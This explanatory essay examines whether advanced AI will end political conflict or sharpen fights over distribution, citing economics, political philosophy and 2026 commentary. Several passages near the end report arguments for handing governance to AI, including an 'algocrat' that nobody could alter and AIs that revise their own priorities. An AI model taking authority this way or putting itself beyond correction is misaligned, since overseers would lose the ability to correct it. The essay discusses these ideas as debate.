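# Will advanced AI end political conflict or intensify the fight over who gets what?

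## What would it mean for AI to end politics?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts of its effect on politics conflict. In September 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted "effectively universal high income" and doubted that money would still matter (Fore 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, leaves open whether AI will destroy jobs on a large scale, but predicts that voters will be "furious about being shut out" if it does so while the economy booms.

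Checking either forecast requires a definition of politics, which is usually defined as the making of binding collective decisions by people who disagree. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron names two conditions for it: a felt need for a common decision, and persistent disagreement about what to decide. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, argues that the need for a common decision is the more basic of the two. Citizens can agree to differ about what an ideally just society looks like, but not about this year's tax rates, because someone has to set them. In a democracy, citizens vote on both the rules that bind everyone and, as Boix (2021) notes in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the distribution of assets.

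Distributive conflict is the political struggle over who receives income, wealth, jobs and public spending, and who bears the costs. Conflicts over values concern what the common rules should allow or forbid, such as abortion, and conflicts over identity concern who belongs to the community and whose customs it honors. In Latham-Gambi's example, two people who both reach for the last biscuit have a clash of interests, but they disagree only if each claims a right to it. More biscuits would end the clash and probably the disagreement too, but they would not help settle a dispute about who may become a citizen.

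David Hume and John Rawls listed moderate scarcity among the conditions under which questions of justice arise, since the idea of a fair share loses its meaning when resources are unlimited. Waldron's conditions for politics do not include scarcity, so on his account a society with unlimited wealth would still have politics as long as its members needed common decisions and disagreed about them.

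One kind of conflict can also turn into another. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which voters can identify mainly with a class or with a cultural group. In the model, faster globalization can shift the main division from class to nation, and people who lost income then want more trade protection and less redistribution. A fall in wages may therefore lead to conflict over borders, which anyone looking only for demands to tax the rich would miss.

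### How a question leaves politics

Depoliticization means removing a question from open political contest. It can happen by agreement, delegation or exclusion, which have little in common except that open conflict may subside afterward.

Agreement means that people stop disagreeing, or stop caring how the matter comes out. Predictions of abundance imply this kind of agreement. Musk says that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle", in which case a housing budget would hardly be worth fighting over. Silence does not prove agreement, though. In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood describes issues that fade because the media, politicians and interest groups talk about them less.

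Delegation hands the decision to someone else while the disagreement continues. Ministers do this when they pass decisions to expert agencies. Technocracy is the general form, in which people or systems chosen for their expertise rule because public questions are thought to have technically correct answers. Forecasts that machines will decide or bargain better than politicians mostly describe delegation, although a machine that found a deal acceptable to everyone would produce agreement. Wood points to fertility treatment and prostitution as issues that the public can go on arguing about even when governments hold them at arm's length.

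Exclusion means that the losers can no longer contest the outcome. According to Boix, they normally accept defeat at the polls because they expect to gain more from living under elections than from backing an authoritarian regime. They have less reason to accept it as the gap grows between what they want and what the majority enacts. Their choice also depends on how hard it is to shut people out, by fraud or by taking away their vote, which changes with the technology available to governments and their opponents. Boix thinks AI seems to strengthen states' powers of monitoring and repression. Under full automation, the owners of capital would collect all the returns from production, and workers could not threaten to strike because no employer would need them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, allows that AI might create a superabundant world but examines a less likely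 outcome, in which it concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

A milder kind of exclusion, which Wood calls discursive depoliticization, works through language. Politicians present an outcome as inevitable, so that nobody thinks to propose an alternative. A government would be doing this if it described mass layoffs as an unavoidable result of technology.

Political exclusion, which none of the optimists promises, makes their forecasts harder to test. A country where the losers cannot object may look as calm as one where nobody lost. Calm is therefore evidence for the optimists' forecasts only where an opposition could still organize and win.

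### What the forecasts predict

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Musk describes an end state, whose date he has pushed back for years, as Fore observes, while the pessimists describe the transition to it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides that transition into stages, from AI as a tool people use, through the full automation of some essential tasks, to the automation of all of them. During the transition, the labor share, the part of national income paid as wages and benefits rather than to owners of capital, would fall steeply. It has already fallen in the United States, from about 64% for most of the postwar period to 58% after the mid-1980s, according to figures Boix cites. Conflict could thus intensify for decades and fade afterwards. Evidence from past shocks is relevant to those decades, but much less so to a world without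 work.

Within that period the forecasts do part company on things that researchers can count.

| What to watch | If conflict fades | If conflict intensifies |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Drifts down as less hangs on the result | Rises, or falls among people who give up on voting |
| Polarization | Voters and legislators converge on economic questions | The center empties, most of all where job losses are heaviest |
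| Support for challengers | Established parties hold their vote | Outsiders gain in the places that AI hits hardest |
| Demand for redistribution | Falls as incomes rise | Rises, or gives way to demands for protection from trade, immigrants or machines |
| Laws passed | Few close votes on taxes and benefits; agencies or AI systems decide more | Contested laws on taxes, job protection and limits on AI |

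Turnout is the weakest of these tests because contented and despairing people both stay home. A fall in demand for redistribution is also ambiguous, for the reason Gennaioli and Tabellini give. Polarization and support for challengers distinguish the forecasts better.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes the most exact prediction on either side. It predicts that anxiety about AI will become a backlash, meaning concrete demands for punitive policies, once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI for it. The two-point figure is a guess based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment costs the incumbent party about one point of the vote. Those estimates come from periods when jobs and output mostly fell together, unlike the situation the essay describes. Other forecasts of conflict are harder to test. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest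 grievance machine ever*, expects anti-AI grievance to reshape global politics more than anything else in the coming years, but gives no threshold for judging the forecast wrong. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* does give a date, and predicts that the argument will center on regulation as well as distribution.

Most research on automation assumes that workers lose first and that politics then turns to compensation, the transfers, insurance or services given to people who lose from an economic change. But *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, suggests that parties may fight over how employers adopt AI before anyone has lost a job. Laws also need some care as evidence, because a law does little without governance capacity, a government's ability to raise money, pass laws, administer programs and be obeyed.

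### Populism, the radical right and polarization

Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Radical-right parties combine nativism (the wish to reserve the country for its native-born group), a belief in strict social order and hostility to the political establishment. The two categories overlap, but a left-wing party that attacks bankers in the name of the people is populist and not radical right. To measure support for either, researchers add up the votes for parties that specialists have classified as populist or radical right. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, also matched election results in fifteen Western European countries to ideology scores from party manifestos. The United States has only two large parties, so researchers look at the Republican share of the vote and at how conservative or liberal the winners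 are.

Polarization is the movement of voters or legislators away from the center toward opposed camps. Autor and colleagues measure it among voters with ten questions from the Pew Research Center. Each question has a left-leaning answer, scored −1, and a right-leaning answer, scored +1, so a respondent's total runs from −10 to +10. The share of Americans between −2 and +2 fell from 48.7% in 2004 to 37.6% in 2015. For legislators, the DW-Nominate score estimates positions from roll-call votes. Another score uses campaign contributions, assuming donors give to candidates who share their views, and also covers donors and losing candidates.

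These measures need not move together. In surveys, hostility toward the other party rose sharply from the mid-1990s, while positions on particular issues did not diverge until the mid-2000s. Autor and colleagues also distinguish polarization, in which support for strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing views grows at the same time, from a simple shift to the right.

### Measuring the politics of an economic shock

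The most closely studied case is the China shock, the surge of Chinese exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and the job losses it caused in competing industries. The surge leveled off in 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) finds that the American areas most exposed to it still had lower employment and income in 2019.

Finding its effect on votes is harder than it sounds. A town that loses its furniture factory may differ from its neighbors in age, schooling or religion, and its politics might have changed anyway. Researchers therefore estimate how hard a shock should have hit each place, given the industries it had beforehand. They call the result shift-share exposure:

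**Exposure of a place = sum over industries of (local employment share × national change per worker)**

Suppose 10% of a town's workers make furniture, 5% make toys, and the rest work in industries that face no new imports. Nationally, imports grow by $4,000 per furniture worker and $10,000 per toy worker. Furniture adds 0.10 × $4,000 = $400 and toys add 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so the town's exposure is $900 per worker. Toys add more, though they employ half as many people, because their imports grew more per worker. A second town with 1% of its workers in furniture and none in toys has an exposure of $40 per worker. The researcher then tests whether votes shifted more in the first town than in the second, after adjusting for other differences between them.

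Studies calculate exposure to imports in different ways. Instead of dollars per worker, Autor and colleagues use import penetration, which is the growth in imports from China divided by the initial size of the American market for the product. They also adjust for the share of jobs in manufacturing, so they compare factory towns with one another instead of with resorts and college towns.

Elections add another difficulty because labor markets and congressional districts have different boundaries. Autor and colleagues divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of a county and a district, and assigned each piece the exposure of its local labor market. Redistricting can also change which party holds a district even if no voter changes their mind. After redistricting, 15.7% of the districts with new boundaries switched parties, compared with 3.8% of those that kept their boundaries,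 so the researchers excluded the years in which a district's boundaries changed.

Researchers also need to know why imports rose. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports and domestic furniture jobs can grow together, and a simple comparison will make foreign competition look less harmful than it was. To deal with this, they use an instrumental variable, or instrument, which affects imports but is otherwise unrelated to local votes. For the United States, Autor and colleagues use Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan. Higher American demand for furniture does not make Australians import more of it, so if Chinese furniture exports to the United States and these other countries all rise at once, the likely cause is that Chinese factories became cheaper and better. The researchers use the other countries' imports to predict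 American ones and relate votes only to the predicted part. Colantone and Stanig similarly use Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the shock to Europe. Studies of robots use robot purchases in other rich countries as a proxy for progress in the technology itself.

The instrument fails if something else affected the same industry everywhere, such as a new machine that cut furniture jobs in every rich country. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, say researchers can defend the method by arguing either that the national changes are as good as random across many industries or that places' starting mixes of industry are unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The first argument is harder to make for robots, because more than 70% of those in the standard data are in the car industry, according to Gallego and Kurer (2022) in *Automation,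 Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. They advise reading robot studies as case studies of that industry.

Even a sound estimate compares places with each other, so it misses any change in mood that spreads evenly across a country. It also averages winners and losers who live in the same place. Measuring exposure makes up for this a little, because it captures automation's effect on votes even when workers blame immigrants or trade for the harm, as Gallego and Kurer warn they may.

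For AI, the closest equivalent is AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or help with. Exposure does not measure job loss, because law or cost may keep people doing tasks that AI could take over, and workers whom AI helps may end up better paid.

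## Would abundance end the conflict over who gets what?

The idea that plenty could make politics unnecessary is more than two hundred years old. In 1816 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon declared that politics was the science of production and predicted that economics would absorb it, as Engels recounts in *Socialism*. Saint-Simon divided society into workers and idlers, and counted manufacturers, merchants and bankers among the workers. Scholars and these businessmen would lead, and the bankers would direct production by regulating credit. The owners would keep their privileges, so he relied more on good management than on equal shares.

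Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that abundance could end class rule, but only after society took the factories from their owners. He thought that the state exists to let one class hold down another, and that classes exist because output barely exceeds what people need to survive. Most people must then work nearly all the time, while a small group runs the law and the government to its own advantage. Engels thought modern industry could produce enough for everyone, so classes would lose their purpose and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". Under private ownership, though, factories already produced more than they could sell, and every ten years or so a slump left machines idle and workers hungry. Twentieth-century communist governments took over the factories, and their states grew. None of them reached the plenty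 that Engels also required, so the record does not settle whether he was right.

Writing in the Depression, Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that compound growth would make living standards in the leading countries four to eight times higher within a century. He asked for no change of ownership. The struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so, and economics could become a job for specialists, "like dentistry". He assumed no important wars and no important rise in population. Both happened, but income per person in Britain and the United States has still risen by an amount within his range. The fifteen-hour week he imagined has not arrived, and legislators still fight over taxes and pensions. But Keynes promised only that subsistence would stop being the main problem, and for most people in those countries it has.

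Hume's *Of Justice* explains why abundance might end the conflict over who gets what. If nature gave everyone whatever they wanted without work, nobody would bother with property, because a person who lost something could pick up another just as good. People already treat air this way. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* illustrates Rawls's similar condition of moderate scarcity with fresh air and clean water, which raised no question of fair shares before the Industrial Revolution. That example also counts against the optimists, because industrial growth made clean air and water scarce and so turned them into political issues.

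### Musk's version

Musk has been making the modern form of the argument for several years. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, like growing vegetables at home when the store sells them, and that in the long run "money will stop being relevant". Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Work will be optional and money will be irrelevant* that Musk's model is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without money.

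On April 17, 2026, Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He wrote that the checks would not cause inflation because robots would increase the supply of goods far faster than the supply of money grew. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), a Reason magazine article that reprints the post, agrees that AI would push prices down but rejects the proposal. Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) calls the inflation claim possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

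By July Musk had moved the date closer, saying in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that "Money won't matter in 2036". He reasoned that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and will not need it once machines supply more of these than anyone could consume.

The checks differ from the end of money because somebody has to decide how large they are, who qualifies and where the funds come from. In a democracy, elected politicians make those decisions. Musk accepts that people will need money "between now and then", so even on his account distribution remains a political question until the machines can meet demand.

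### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI and robots will multiply output many times over.
2. What people want is limited, and machines can supply all of it.
3. The output will reach everyone, including people who own nothing and earn nothing.
4. People fight over distribution because goods are scarce.

If all four hold, distributive conflict ends once output is large enough.

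The first premise is a forecast about technology. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that she expects full automation eventually but doubts Musk's dates, because robots are expensive and highly specialized. Musk says that AI is now short of electricity and cooling. Still, the growth under discussion would be large. The investor Vinod Khosla suggests that American output per person could reach about $1 million if it grew by 5% a year for fifty years. Over that period, 5% growth multiplies income about 11.5 times, compared with 2.7 times at 2%. The rest of the argument is worth testing on the assumption that something like this happens.

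The fourth premise is sound but leaves out conflicts over values and identity. Estlund (2016) argues in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* that questions of justice might arise even among morally flawless people. Most of the dispute about AI, however, concerns the second and third premises.

### A deal becomes possible, and so does a bigger fight

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners receive 40. AI then doubles output to 200. Because machines now compete with workers, wages fall by a third to 40, while owners' income rises to 160.

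A transfer from owners to workers can make up for the workers' loss. Workers need at least 20 to get back to where they started, and owners can give up as much as 120 before they are worse off than they were. Any transfer between 20 and 120 leaves both groups better off than before AI.

| Transfer | Workers | Owners | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | Workers lose 20, owners gain 120 |
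| 20 | 60 | 140 | Owners keep the whole gain |
| 70 | 110 | 90 | Each group gains 50 |
| 80 | 120 | 80 | Both incomes double |
| 120 | 160 | 40 | Workers get the whole gain |

The range of possible deals is 100 wide, which equals the growth in output. The two are always equal because the smallest acceptable transfer is the fall in wages, the largest is the rise in owners' income, and the difference is the rise in total output. If output had tripled to 300 with wages still at 40, the range would have been 200 wide. More growth makes a mutually beneficial deal easier to find, but it also raises the amount the two sides can fight over.

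Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as fair. An equal split of the gains requires a transfer of 70, while keeping each group's old share of income requires 80. Owners may also reject the comparison with the past, because once AI is in place they keep 160 unless the law changes, so any transfer looks like a loss. The range of acceptable transfers shrinks if taxation wastes resources. If owners lose 1.25 for every 1 that workers receive, the most that workers can receive on terms owners will accept falls from 120 to 96.

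Jackson and Kanik (2026) reach similar conclusions in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, using a formal model with several kinds of worker. Wages fall for people whose tasks AI can do, such as customer service staff. They rise in line with total output for workers whom AI helps but does not replace, such as nurses, and faster than output for the engineers who build AI. Conflict therefore arises between groups of workers as well as between workers and owners.

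Jackson and Kanik compare two goals for a tax on the engineers. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because as the engineers' incomes grow, a lower rate pays for the same help. If the aim is for all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. Two parties that back the same tax in the early years could later want very different rates. When a single firm controls AI, its early profits grow more slowly than the losses of displaced workers, so in the model the government at first has to tax the engineers as well as the firm's profits. The model assumes that taxes on wages do not discourage work, which makes redistribution look easier than it would be.

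It is unclear whether the winners will agree to pay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that a solution will "involve taxes on people like me", and OpenAI has called for greater reliance on taxes on capital. Marinescu is less hopeful, telling Rogelberg in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (2026) that people who do well out of AI may later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Sharing the gains is easier to support before anyone knows who the winners are, which is an argument for settling the terms early.

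In July 2026, Khosla replied to Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering, writing that he would "modify" it to say this will happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Musk expects abundance to come first and make the conflict over who gets what pointless, while Khosla thinks voters and politicians must settle that conflict before most people see the abundance. "Capitalism operates by the permission of democracy", Khosla wrote in the summary of his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, where he calls for redistribution and "transition funds" like those that Norway built from oil.

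Khosla has said that labor accounts for $15 trillion of American output and that this "will mostly go away", as Fortune (2026) reported. A settlement that replaced even half of that $15 trillion would cost $7.5 trillion a year, roughly the federal government's total current spending. Lichtenberg notes that Khosla and Musk both have a financial stake in AI, but Khosla's warning does little to help sell the technology.

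### Goods that machines cannot multiply

Keynes saw a weakness in the second premise. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them makes them superior to others. He thought the absolute needs might soon be satisfied, but that the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. He mentioned this in passing and based his forecast on the absolute needs.

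In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things whose value depends on having more or better than others, or on a supply that cannot grow. If everyone has a degree, it no longer gives anyone an advantage in competing for the best jobs. When users of X asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, he stood by his promise, eWeek reported in *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build many more towers with penthouses on top, but few would have good views in a city full of towers.

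The same problem is more serious with land. If workers and owners in the economy of 200 spend the same fraction of their incomes on a fixed amount of land, each group's share of the land matches its share of income. Before AI, workers had 60% of income and so held 60% of the land. After a transfer of 20, they can buy as many ordinary goods as before, or more if prices fall, but their income of 60 is now only 30% of the total. Owners outbid them, and their share of the land falls to 30%. Only the transfer of 80, which restores the old income shares, would let workers keep the land they had. No transfer can leave both groups with more land, so the range of mutually beneficial deals disappears.

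Hume observed that people turn scarce things into property. In a country where land is plentiful and water rare, he wrote, people may own the water and leave the land in common. If AI made manufactured goods nearly free, income and political effort would shift toward whatever remained limited, which might include land.

The amount of conflict would depend on who hands out the scarce goods. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, Khosla expects people to strive for status, reputation and mastery of a skill. Chess titles and reputations as a cook are scarce, but no government allocates them and few people vote on them. Building permits, places at public universities and rights of residence come from the state, so they would remain political however cheap everything else became.

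### Who owns the machines

Ownership of the AI systems is scarce in a similar way. Machines can produce more of almost anything else, but the shares in a company, or the votes that control it, always add up to 100%.

In *The Abundance Paradox*, a commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Kalash argues that while most people earn their living by working, markets largely settle who gets what. If their labor is no longer needed, distribution becomes "a political choice rather than a market outcome". Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, or AI companies could pay stipends to their users, who would then depend on a firm they cannot vote out. Kalash expects a mixture, because most governments cannot build the most advanced systems and companies lack the legitimacy to govern.

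The Economist's interviewer asked Musk whether he would sell robots or sell what his own robots produced. Musk replied that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI far smarter than himself, and said he hoped it would have good values and want people to prosper. If he is right about control, ownership would hardly matter, but people's prosperity would depend entirely on the AI's values. If owners do keep control, Engels's question about who holds the means of production comes back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved some way toward that question. He once favored a universal basic income and now prefers "collective ownership", Rogelberg reports.

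### Would AI freeze wealth where it is?

Some writers on AI think that capital will matter more than ever after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Today a talented poor person can get ahead by finding a good job or founding a company. AGI would do that work better, so this route would close. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return on savings. Someone who starts with $1 million and someone who starts with $10,000 might both see their money grow a thousandfold. The second would have $10 million and live well, but would still own a hundredth as much as the first, and their descendants would inherit the same gap. The starting gap could widen before AGI if shares in AI companies rise much faster than everything else.

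Scott Alexander sets out this argument and replies to it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He admits that some of his replies are speculative. Large families might divide fortunes, for example, but he doubts this would matter, because some of the rich would have few children. He gives more weight to taxation by democratic governments. Voters who tolerate great wealth while the economy needs capitalists may feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them forever", and could tax fortunes until the fortunes grew more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 5% a year and a fortune by 4% after tax, the fortune would halve relative to the economy about every 72 years. Alexander finds this outcome "pretty likely".

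Alexander himself gives some reason for doubt, noting that American supporters of a wealth tax have been fighting hard and losing. Under the argument for frozen wealth, governments may also have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. Even if Alexander is right, inequality would shrink because the poorer side kept fighting over distribution and won, so politics would not have ended.

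The prediction that wealth gaps will freeze permanently is also too simple. Equal returns preserve the gap only if everyone saves the same proportion of their money. People with small holdings usually have to spend a larger share of what they have, so the gap could widen. Gaps could also open between people who started with the same amount. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and returns of a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invested half would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbor who spent it all would have nothing saved. People born later would start far behind both, and he suspects the largest gap might be between generations.

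Alexander also replies that there may be almost nothing left to buy. He thinks land on Earth and authentic old art would soar in value, but he is not especially troubled if some people own more prestige goods than others. That is reasonable for paintings but less convincing for land, because where people live affects who their neighbors are and which schools and governments they have.

### Do richer societies fight less bitterly?

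Even if abundance does not end political conflict, optimists have a good argument that it could make the conflict less fierce. The losers of a political fight may go hungry in a poor country but only lose a vacation in a rich one. As incomes rise, defeat becomes easier to bear, so people may care less about winning at any cost. Hume offers some support for this. He wrote that when possessions are unequal, "we rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich", which implies that each extra pound matters less to someone who already has many.

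The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, who reported in 1997 that no democracy had collapsed between 1950 and 1990 in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Losing parties in rich countries have generally accepted defeat and waited for the next election. But a democracy can survive while its parties grow more hostile. Most families in those countries also lived on wages, so we can learn little from them about rich countries where wages collapse.

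The argument also has a gap, because growth alone does not lower the stakes if people care about percentages or about keeping up with others. Suppose a new law costs a family 10% of its income. The family loses $2,000 if it earns $20,000, and $20,000 if it earns $200,000. A richer family will mind less only if losing the same percentage hurts less at higher incomes, which is a stronger claim than Hume's.

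American experience since 2000 is discouraging for the optimists. Average income grew between 2004 and 2015, yet Pew surveys show that the political center shrank over the same years. The optimists can fairly answer that the growth was unevenly shared, and that politics might have been calmer if more people had benefited. But their case then depends on the third premise again, because the money can moderate people's politics only if they receive it.

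Material comfort may not be enough even then. Keynes looked ahead to the age of leisure with "dread" and feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people trained to strive. Musk has similarly warned that a high universal income could come with social unrest because people's jobs would no longer matter (Fortune, 2026).

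## Could AI settle political disputes by expertise or bargaining?

Even a very rich society would have to decide who gets the best land, who controls the machines and how much of the output goes to people who own nothing. Two arguments suggest that AI could take most of the conflict out of such decisions. The first is that people disagree largely because they know too little, so better knowledge would leave less to dispute and an expert could replace politicians. The second is that AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, could make bargaining so easy that neighbors, firms and towns would use something closer to a market to settle matters that now go to government.

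### The end of ideology

The argument that knowledge can settle political disputes is older than AI. In *The End of Ideology* (1960), the American sociologist Daniel Bell argued that the major nineteenth-century ideologies, above all Marxism, had lost their hold on Western intellectuals, most of whom now accepted a welfare state and a mixed economy. The political scientist Robert Lane made a broader forecast in *The Decline of Politics and Ideology in a Knowledgeable Society* (1966). He distinguished a domain of politics, where people decide by calculating influence or electoral advantage, from a domain of knowledge, where they work out how best to carry out values they already share. Lane thought the domain of politics was shrinking and the domain of knowledge was growing.

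Within a few years of the publication of Daniel Bell's *The End of Ideology*, Americans were protesting over Vietnam and civil rights. In *The End of Ideology Revisited (Part I)*, Bell (1988) complained that critics had treated the radicalism of the 1960s as disproof of the book, which was better known for its title than its contents. He said he had never dismissed ideals and that the book's last section had predicted new ideologies would come from the Third World. Bell also quoted a more balanced verdict from the French sociologist Raymond Aron. Aron wrote that the diagnosis still held because no new system of doctrine had replaced Marxism-Leninism, but that the weakening of that doctrine had encouraged widespread protest instead of pragmatic politics.

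Lane's 1966 forecast did worse. Governments have far more expert advice than they had then, yet the American political center has shrunk since 2004. Optimists about AI can reply that human experts were too few, too biased or too easy to ignore, and that AI will have none of these problems.

### If AI decided better, would democracy keep its value?

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as the philosopher Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician*. Support exceeded 75% in China but was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. AI politicians would not tire, would be hard to bribe and could read everything relevant to a decision.

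The proposals differ in how much they leave to voters. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. The physicist César Hidalgo would give every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, and let the bots negotiate laws. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", in which a government uses data on people's travel, purchases and searches to learn what they want. Lechterman objects that such data may record people's vices better than their values, since someone who scrolls through bad news all night may wish they did not.

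Lechterman's most radical case is the "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would consult citizens' preferences but decide for itself which ones deserved weight. Today's systems are too biased and too easy to hack for this, but he asks what would follow if engineers fixed those faults and the algocrat governed better than any parliament.

The answer depends on why democracy is valuable. Some philosophers value it for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that they would have to regard handing power to a better ruler as a moral obligation. Others value democracy because equal votes express the belief that nobody is inherently worthier than anyone else. He doubts that this rules out an algocrat, or AI ruler, because it would not live among people as a social superior or demand privileges. The weakness in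 this argument is that a company or government would build and run the system and could alter it, and the people in charge of it would live among everyone else. An algocrat that nobody could alter would avoid that problem, but nobody could correct its mistakes.

A third group holds that people need to see the laws they live under as their own work, and would feel like strangers in a world that a machine had arranged, even if it had done so well. Lechterman thinks this interest is real but suspects that many people would trade it for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

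### Means and ends

Comparing an algocrat with a parliament assumes that people agree on what makes one decision better than another. Suppose an AI forecasts, with perfect accuracy, that one tax plan will raise national income by 5% but cut the incomes of the poorest tenth by 3%, while a second will raise national income by 2% and leave everyone better off. Voters who accept both forecasts can still disagree about which plan is better. An expert can tell them how best to reach a goal, but the choice of goal remains theirs. Lane's domain of knowledge had the same limit, because it covered only how to pursue agreed values. Bell wrote in his 1960 book that anyone proposing a utopia had to specify who would pay for it.

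Better forecasts could still settle many disputes. If many people back the first plan because they wrongly believe it helps the poor, a forecast they trust will change their minds. Disputes based on mistakes would shrink, leaving those in which people understand who gains and who loses.

Some advocates of AI rule think machines could also reason better about which goals to pursue. In a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Even if such an AI found the right answer to a moral question, some people would still disagree with it and need a reason to obey, so Waldron's conditions for politics would still hold.

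Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, attacked the idea of technical neutrality in a 1929 lecture. He argued that since the wars of religion, Europeans had kept looking for neutral ground where they could stop fighting. They had moved from theology to metaphysics, then to morality, economics and finally technology, and had fought over each in turn. Technology seemed the most neutral because anyone can use it. Schmitt thought this was why it could not bring peace, since every side can use it as a weapon and it gives no guidance about what to use it for.

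Several governments' experiences with algorithms fit his argument. In 2017 Toronto and a sister company of Google announced a plan to use sensors and AI to manage energy, parking and waste in part of the city. Residents and activists objected to the surveillance, and the project collapsed after three years of argument. During the pandemic, Britain dropped an algorithm that predicted students' exam grades. The Dutch government used a biased fraud-detection system, wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child benefits, and resigned over it in 2021. The British and Dutch systems worked badly, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat one that worked well. The Toronto dispute was about what the company and the city would know about residents, which more accurate software would not have settled.

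O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds the same problem in the vocabulary of AI companies. "Alignment", the effort to make AI do what humans want, sounds like an engineering task, although humans want different things. He also calls the companies' warnings about AI "politics masked as predictions". A forecast can serve its author's interests and still be correct, though O'Sullivan may be right about the companies' motives.

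### Do people come to accept algorithms by living with them?

Some technologists expect resistance to fade as people get used to systems that work. Researchers tested this in a field experiment that began in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. They first asked American workers whether they would support replacing a human with an algorithm in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. The workers generally opposed this, most strongly when the decision would punish someone.

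The researchers then offered the workers more work, which paid $3 to those judged suitable for a demanding task and $1 to the rest. They told some workers that an algorithm had judged them and others that a member of staff had. In reality they assigned the outcomes at random, and everyone did the same job, rating the tone of expert comments. Some workers read comments that mostly praised AI, some read mostly critical ones and others read about fashion. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers the policy questions again, and about 1,500 answered.

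Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views of algorithmic government, whether they had received the good job or the bad one, but they were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss. Reading comments about AI had more influence on their opinions. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read praise of AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building, and those who read criticism were 8 points less likely. Even initial skeptics became more favorable to AI after reading the praise. Neither kind of comment had much effect on views about using AI in parole decisions.

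Briefly encountering a hiring algorithm is very different from living under an AI government, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. Still, the experiment is evidence against the hope that familiarity alone will lead people to consent to AI government. The workers changed their minds when they read arguments, as people do on other political questions. Republicans and Democrats started out with similar views, so party loyalty had not yet shaped their answers.

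### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, November 25, 2026).

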